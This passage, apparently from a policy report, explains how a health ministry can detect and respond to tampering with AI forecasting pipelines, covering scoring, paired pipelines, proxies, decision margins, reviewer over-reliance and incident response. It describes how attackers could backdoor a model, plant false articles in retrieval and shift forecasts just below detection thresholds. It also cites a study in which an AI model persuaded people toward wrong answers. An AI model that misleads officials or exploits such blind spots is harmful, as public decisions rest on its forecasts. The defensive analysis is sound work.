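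After the models were given the fact, their forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, measured against the true chance. A baseline that ignored the fact and used average results from other games had an error of 0.064, and no model beat it. Forecasting the true chance as it stood before the fact was revealed would have given an error of 0.015, so much of the models' error came from misjudging the game itself. When the fact should have moved a forecast by more than 0.05, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

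An average squared error of 0.119 means a typical error of about 0.34, nearly five times the attacker's change to A. A good pipeline should do better, because policy forecasters know far more about the world than these models knew about a strange game, and because Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings. Even so, a ministry has little reason to trust a lead of 0.03 until it has measured its own pipeline's errors on conditional questions.

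Results were more encouraging on causal questions in Starsim, a disease simulator. The models forecast infections among 5,000 simulated people if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. After adjusting for scale, their errors were about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%. This is perhaps because predicting that an epidemic will collapse is easier than predicting how much partial vaccination will slow it.

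With no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat simple textbook equations for how infections spread. A health ministry can run such equations in seconds, so it should compare their results with its AI forecasts for both A and B.

### Learning from cases where someone used A

If the ministry cannot choose at random nationwide, it can run a pilot. It could assign 20 districts by lot, ten to A and ten to B, then extend the better measure to the rest of the country. This assumes that the districts don't affect one another and that A would work as well on a larger scale. But infections may spread from B's districts into A's, and a pilot often gets the best staff.

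Ten districts are also too few to detect a small change to a forecast. A should succeed in 5.5 of them on average if its forecast of 0.55 is honest, compared with 6.2 if someone lowered the forecast from 0.62. A pilot is much better at detecting an attacker who lowered A's forecast a lot. If the forecast were 0.10, the ministry could treat four or more successes as a warning. That would happen 1% of the time if the forecast was right, but 95% of the time if the true chance was 0.60. Comparing weekly case counts would provide more information than counting each district as a success or failure.

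Rolling out a measure in stages gives similar evidence and is easier politically, since every district eventually gets it. If the districts that go first are chosen at random, the others show what happens without the measure in the meantime. But the ministry has to learn from the early stages before officials become committed to finishing the rollout.

If another country has already chosen A, the ministry can use its own pipeline to forecast whether that country will contain its outbreak, then score the forecast. This tests the pipeline's forecasts about A without using A at home. It detects tampering only if the attacker has biased forecasts about A everywhere. The test would miss a backdoor or false article that concerns only the ministry's own country.

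Comparing results between countries is harder, because countries' circumstances affect what they choose. If countries with severe outbreaks tend to choose A, A will look worse than it is, as in the table of mild and severe outbreaks. Some decisions allow no comparison. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, predicts global temperatures under several levels of pollution, but there is only one atmosphere, so we can't observe the results of more than one level.

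A ministry that makes many similar choices can also study the close ones. Districts where A was ahead by 0.01 are probably much like those where B was ahead by 0.01, so results in the first group give an idea of what A would have done in the second. This comparison assumes that small, accidental differences decide which option is ahead in a close district. An attacker who changes which option is ahead breaks that assumption, but may leave a visible pattern. If B is narrowly ahead in 60 districts and A in only 20, the ministry should check whether the forecasts for A were tampered with. The pattern also has innocent explanations, and an attacker can hide it by changing the forecasts enough that the affected districts no longer look close.

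### Using questions that resolve whatever the ministry chooses

The ministry can have its pipeline predict something that the ministry can observe even if it rejects A. For example, it could commission a small laboratory test of each measure and seal the results until the pipeline has predicted them. It could then score both predictions and still use the measure that looks best.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, call the observable result a proxy. In their simulations, each proxy is positive two-thirds of the time if the option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail, so it is a weak guide to any single decision. Lowering the forecast for A from 0.62 to 0.55 lowers the implied chance of a positive proxy by only a third as much, from 0.540 to 0.517. Detecting that change would take about 2,800 decisions,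 compared with 6,240 if the ministry used A at random 5% of the time. The ministry would also never have to use the worse option. With a proxy that was right 90% of the time, it would need about 490 decisions.

The proxy has to be independent of the forecasts, and nobody who makes the forecasts can have any influence over it. An attacker could also predict the laboratory result honestly and lower only the final forecast for A. To prevent this, the ministry can use a fixed formula to calculate the final forecast from the predicted laboratory result. The method is only as reliable as the relationship between laboratory results and outcomes in real outbreaks, which the ministry has to measure in cases where it knows both.

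Forecasts also rest on intermediate claims, and some of those resolve whichever option wins. Suppose A will work only if its manufacturer has enough doses ready by 1 May. The pipeline gives that an 80% chance, and gives A a 77.5% chance of working if the doses are ready, for a total of 0.62. An attacker has two ways to lower the total to 0.55:

| What the attacker lowers | Doses ready | A works if the doses are ready | Total | Questions needed to detect it |
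|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the doses are ready | 0.71 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 157 |
| The chance that A works with them | 0.80 | 0.688 | 0.55 | No number is enough if the ministry never uses A |

The ministry can check the manufacturer's stock on 1 May even if it has chosen B. Breaking a forecast into claims therefore leaves fewer false claims an attacker can make without being caught. It can't make every claim checkable, because at least one must concern what A does when someone uses it. Reviewers can concentrate on the evidence for that claim.

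An independent forecast of A is usually the fastest check because it does not require an observed outcome. With the usual disagreement of 0.08 between the two pipelines, comparing their forecasts across about eight similar decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting that someone had lowered the forecast of A by 0.07 in all of them, provided that the second pipeline had not been tampered with too.

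A human panel has a further weakness, because nobody can score its members on an option the ministry rejects. If they expect the ministry to choose B, they may put little effort into forecasting A. Wang and Pfeiffer describe methods that reward people when their reports agree but penalise those who always give the same answer. These methods fail if the panellists collude. A ministry could at least ask for forecasts of A before it says which measure it prefers.

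### Replaying a simulated outbreak

In a simulator, the ministry can see the results of both measures. It could recreate an outbreak like its own, run A and B 1,000 times each, and give the pipeline a report on the outbreak as it stood before either measure began. The share of runs in which A succeeds would be within about 0.03 of A's true chance of success in the simulator in 95% of cases. If, over many simulated outbreaks, the pipeline's forecasts are usually about right for B but 0.07 too low for A, someone should investigate the model.

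There is some evidence that forecasting errors in simulated worlds carry over to the real world. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile estimates 55.8% of the time, rather than the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues found that models also set their high estimates too low when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States.

Whether tampering shows up in the simulator depends on how the attacker did it. A general bias against vaccines probably would, but a backdoor that responds to one country might stay inactive unless the report names that country. A false news article would have no effect unless the testers included it. The test therefore covers only the model and its instructions, and the ministry still has to check its documents separately.

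The ministry might also use the simulator to predict the real outbreak, which would give it another forecast for A. Any mistake in the simulator would then matter, such as wrongly assuming that people will obey a quarantine. An attacker could alter that assumption as easily as any other part of the pipeline, and running the simulation more times would reduce random error without correcting the mistake.

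### When a forecast changes its own outcome

The outcome of the option the ministry chose can also mislead it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast that Covid cases will rise. Officials respond by imposing social distancing, which prevents the rise and makes the forecast look wrong. In an extreme case, where officials act whenever the forecast chance of a rise is above 50% and their action always works, no single forecast can be right.

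Forecasting each option separately usually solves this problem. The pipeline can correctly predict that cases will rise without distancing and fall with it, whichever officials choose. But this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' choice.

That condition fails if the public sees the forecast. Suppose an attacker raises B's forecast from 0.58 to 0.66, and people follow B's rules more carefully because they expect it to work. If this raises B's true chance to 0.64, the gap between forecast and results shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, and the ministry would need about 3,500 uses of B to detect the change, instead of 217. If the true chance rose to 0.66, the forecast would match the results, and no amount of scoring would reveal the tampering. A might still have been the better choice, since a similar boost could have raised its chance from 0.62 to 0.70.

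A pessimistic forecast can work the same way. If hospitals expect B to fail, they may assign fewer staff to it, and its failure will then seem to confirm the forecast.

The ministry can reduce this effect by withholding the forecast from the people who carry out the measure until the result is known. Boeken and colleagues also mention Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before policy could change much. To measure the effect, the ministry could show the forecast to a random half of the districts and compare their results with those of the other half. It should also record the second pipeline's forecast before publishing the first, so that the second forecast for B would still be about 0.58 however much the published 0.66 later changed people's behaviour.

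## Deciding and responding when a forecast may have been tampered with

A ministry can run every available check and still miss a small change to a forecast. It therefore needs a way to make decisions that allows for undetected tampering, and a plan for responding when someone finds signs of it.

### How big a lead has to be

Let *t* be the largest change to one forecast that the ministry's checks would miss. Suppose the pipeline reports *a* for measure A and *b* for measure B. At worst, an attacker has raised A's forecast by *t* and lowered B's by *t*, so A's honest lead is at least

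(*a* − *b*) − 2*t*

The ministry should therefore prefer A on the forecasts alone only if *a* − *b* is greater than 2*t*. To estimate *t*, staff can tamper with a copy of their own pipeline and note the largest change that their colleagues fail to notice. If two untampered pipelines usually disagree by 0.08, a single change of 0.07 would often pass, so 0.07 is a reasonable starting figure. Here is what it means for the health ministry:

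| Measure | Forecast the ministry sees | Possible honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.65 |

B leads by 0.03 but needs to lead by more than 0.14, so the ministry can't choose B on these forecasts alone. When officials compare one forecast with a fixed threshold, as in the evacuation decision, tampering can shift only one number, so the gap has to exceed *t* instead of 2*t*. In both cases *t* covers only tampering, so even a lead of 0.15 gives no protection against errors in forecasts that haven't been tampered with.

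If the minister has to choose within the hour and has no other evidence, B is still the better choice. Choosing B would lower the chance of success by at most 0.11 compared with choosing A (if A is really 0.62 and B 0.51), while choosing A would lower it by at most 0.17 compared with choosing B. With more time, the ministry can seek other evidence, delay, or pick whichever measure is easier to reverse.

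### What the caution costs when nobody is attacking

Suppose that A's lead over B varies from decision to decision along a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even with no attacker, many choices would fail the 2*t* test:

| *t* | Lead required | Choices the forecasts cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 65% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |

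Suppose that, without tampering, the forecasts would be a 0.62 chance of containing the outbreak with option A and 0.58 with option B, and that each week of waiting lowers both by 0.01. If containment is worth 1 billion, a week's delay costs 10 million on average and wrongly choosing B costs 40 million. Waiting a week to guard against tampering is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-four chance of preventing the wrong choice. Spending a day checking the documents about A costs far less, so the ministry should do that first.

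An attacker can exploit a rule that automatically falls back on the reversible option. Suppose A would lead by 0.20 without tampering and B is easier to reverse. Lowering A's forecast by 0.07 cuts its lead to 0.13, just under the 0.14 required, and the ministry switches to B. The attacker could not have changed the decision if the ministry had followed the higher forecast. The ministry should choose the reversible option only if the quick checks have failed to settle the matter and the ministry could change course in time.

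### Whether people notice a wrong forecast

Officials who review a forecast may absorb its error instead of providing other evidence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 69 participants acted as city managers. They made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, whatever its label. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system and 0.55 to advice labelled as coming from a human expert, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

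Suppose an epidemiologist at the ministry privately puts measure A at 0.62, then sees the altered forecast of 0.55. With a weight of 0.65 on the AI, the revised estimate is

0.35 × 0.62 + 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.575

A's estimate is just below B's 0.58, so the attack would still succeed after the review. With a weight of 0.55, A's estimate would be 0.582 and A would stay ahead.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on AI help with forecasting, asked 991 people six questions with numerical answers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in a month. Some used an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster. Others used a flawed assistant, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. When asked directly, the flawed assistant gave forecasts that were 13% to 471% off. Its users were still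 more accurate than the control group, by about as much as users of the good assistant (the gains were 24% and 28%). Without one question that had a large effect on the results, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one.

This doesn't show that bad advice is harmless. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment does not isolate why accuracy rose. People may have used the flawed assistant's sound reasoning and ignored its least plausible numbers. Ignoring implausible numbers would not stop an attacker who moves a forecast from 0.62 to 0.55, because both are plausible.

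Advice that steers people towards a particular wrong answer does more damage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) paired quiz-takers with a persuader and warned them that its input might not be helpful. The quiz mixed trivia, illusions and forecasting questions. People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when people paid to mislead them argued for the wrong answers, and to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

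Experience helps only if people find out when the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss hard reasoning questions with an AI that was either always right or always wrong in the answer it argued for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record made no difference in that case. Officials never get that feedback on forecasts about options they rejected.

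Training may help, although the evidence comes from a much easier task than forecasting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed aircraft to 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so training people to be suspicious isn't enough. Participants could also check each aircraft against a guide, which isn't possible when estimating the chance that A will contain an outbreak.

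The way the ministry presents a forecast may also affect whether reviewers notice that it is wrong. On reasoning puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from a wrong AI answer 37.5% of the time when they saw the AI's probability for it, but 16.2% of the time when they saw a written explanation from a language model. A fluent explanation may make a busy reader less likely to check. The ministry should still keep explanations, because auditors need them, but it could give reviewers the documents and the two pipelines' numbers first, and the written rationale afterwards.

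Reviewers should also write down their own forecasts before they see the pipeline's. In training exercises, staff can alter some old forecasts, ask reviewers to identify the altered ones, and reveal the answers immediately afterwards. The share that reviewers catch is a far better guide to the value of human review than how confident they are.

### A named person, and what that person needs

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and humans to judge and take responsibility from there, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). There are good reasons to make one named person responsible for the decision. Somebody has to weigh things the forecast leaves out, such as whether the public will accept a quarantine, and parliament needs someone to question afterwards. That person also has a reason to ask where the forecast's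 probability came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

A signature adds little if the person signing can't check anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that when people have to approve every decision, there are so many that they end up rubber-stamping them. We also can't assume that a person and an AI together will outperform the better of the two alone, since studies typically fail to find this, according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026).

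The reply is right about most arrangements that ministries are likely to set up by default, but that is a reason to give the named person more power and fewer decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. For the choice between A and B, that means an official who can postpone the decision, has the independent pipeline's forecast and the main documents, has at least a few hours to read them, and has no tie to either supplier. A ministry that makes 1,000 forecasts a year can do this for the twenty or so that matter most, but not for all of them.

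When a scheme pays out within minutes, nobody can review each forecast. The named person can instead approve the trigger beforehand, require automatic checks and keep the power to suspend payments.

Officials will also judge forecasts better if they sometimes make their own, because an official who has never estimated A's chances has nothing to compare with 0.55. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of a forecast's value lies in the thinking that produces it, which people miss when they only read the answer.

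### What to do after an alarm

Suppose a paired comparison suggests that someone has lowered forecasts for measure A by about 0.07.

The first step is to preserve the archive. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends copying the evidence before trying to contain the attack. The copy should include the retrieval database, the model's weights and its raw outputs, which the model may not reproduce if it is run again. If staff begin by deleting a suspicious article, they may destroy the only proof that the pipeline read it.

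The ministry should then freeze all changes to the model, settings, source lists and questions, and ask any vendor to keep the current version. It should immediately tell anyone preparing to act on a forecast about A that tampering is suspected, even if the investigation is unfinished. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that some organisations let an intruder continue in a controlled setting to gather evidence, but warns that the delay can be dangerous. Letting an intruder continue is rarely worth the risk during an outbreak.

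Next, auditors rerun the forecast from clean inputs. They should check the clean copies first, since an attacker may have reached the backups as well. Changing one part at a time helps to find the fault:

| Documents | Model | Forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The one in use | 0.55 |
| Clean | The one in use | 0.55 |
| Original | The approved copy | 0.62 |

These results suggest that the problem is in the model in use. If switching to clean documents alone had raised the forecast to 0.62, the auditors would look for a planted article. Each figure should again be an average of about 30 runs.

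If every combination gives 0.55, the forecast may be free of tampering, or the approved model may have been biased all along. The auditors then need to compare the forecast with one from the independent pipeline. If that pipeline gives 0.63, the difference would not prove tampering, but it would be a reason to keep the main forecast out of the decision while they investigate further.

The ministry must also find out which past decisions the attacker could have changed. It can list every decision that used forecasts from the affected model or source, and mark those whose recorded margin was smaller than the suspected shift:

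| Decision | Recorded margin | Could a shift of 0.07 have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a leaflet campaign | 0.01 | Yes |
| Choose between A and B | 0.03 | Yes |
| Stockpile antiviral drugs | 0.10 | No |
| Close the border | 0.30 | No |

The limit is 0.14 if the attacker could have moved two rival forecasts in opposite directions. Because the 0.07 is an estimate, a careful auditor would also check decisions slightly above the limit. The choice between A and B comes first because much more depends on it than on leaflets.

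This requires a record of which forecasts influenced which decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes regularly reviewing that influence in US intelligence, mainly to make forecasts more useful.

The ministry then informs everyone affected, including the vendor and other agencies that use the same pipeline, and, where the law requires it, the police or a regulator. If an employee or B's supplier is under suspicion, lawyers should decide who hears what and when.

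Finally, officials should revisit any decision they can still change and compare the options as they stand today, regardless of why the ministry chose B. If the ministry has already started B, and A still offers a 0.04 higher chance of success, switching is worth 40 million on average. That justifies a switch that costs 20 million but not one that costs 50 million.

The ministry should settle in advance who may do each of these things. CoSAI's sample plan makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, and makes the legal team accountable for public statements. A forecasting pipeline also needs a separation between people who want a particular policy and people who rule on the evidence:

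| Power | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Declare an incident and suspend a forecast | An incident lead from outside the forecasting team |
| Copy and keep the evidence | The outside body that holds the archive |
| Freeze and restore the pipeline | Engineers, with the incident lead's written approval |
| Rule on whether someone altered the forecast | Auditors who do not report to the minister |
| Choose a policy in the meantime | The minister |
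| Make public statements | The press office, after the auditors and lawyers have checked the facts |

A minister can ignore a forecast but should not have the power to rule that it was tampered with. Otherwise, a minister who prefers one option could use that power to dismiss a forecast that favors another.

### When the attacker wants forecasts distrusted

Some attackers would be satisfied if officials stopped trusting the forecasts. They could leave an obvious fake article for auditors to find, circulate a forged briefing or make an accusation. If a rumour leads officials to ignore an untampered flood forecast of 0.12, the town faces the same expected loss as if someone had lowered the forecast to 0.09.

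The 2*t* rule can make this worse. In the earlier example, an attacker who persuades the ministry to raise *t* from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the share of choices that the forecasts cannot settle from 50% to 82%, without altering any forecast. The ministry should therefore change *t* only when its own tests or a confirmed incident justify it, and suspend only the forecasts that share the suspect source or model.

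Election officials have much more experience with false allegations. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's hand count of about five million ballots confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Many people still believed the result was fraudulent, but the state could answer the allegation with evidence because the paper ballots predated it. Courts and officials could act on that evidence whether or not the public was convinced. As the critics of the Texas audit showed, officials also have to explain beforehand why a small sample can be enough, because an explanation given afterwards sounds like an excuse.

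A ministry can use its archive and published hashes to rebut a false allegation. Suppose the press publishes a forged briefing in which the pipeline gave measure A only 0.30. Auditors can open the numbered file, show that its hash matches the published one, and report that the file contains 0.55. If the file has to stay secret, outside auditors can check it and publicly describe what they did.

A matching hash cannot rule out that someone lowered A's forecast before the ministry published the hash. To check for that, the auditors need the rerun and the independent forecast, because the ministry chose B and they will never be able to compare A's forecast with an actual outcome. The press office should therefore say exactly what the auditors have checked and what they are still checking. A flat denial on the first day could turn out to be wrong, which would give people good reason to distrust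 its next denial.
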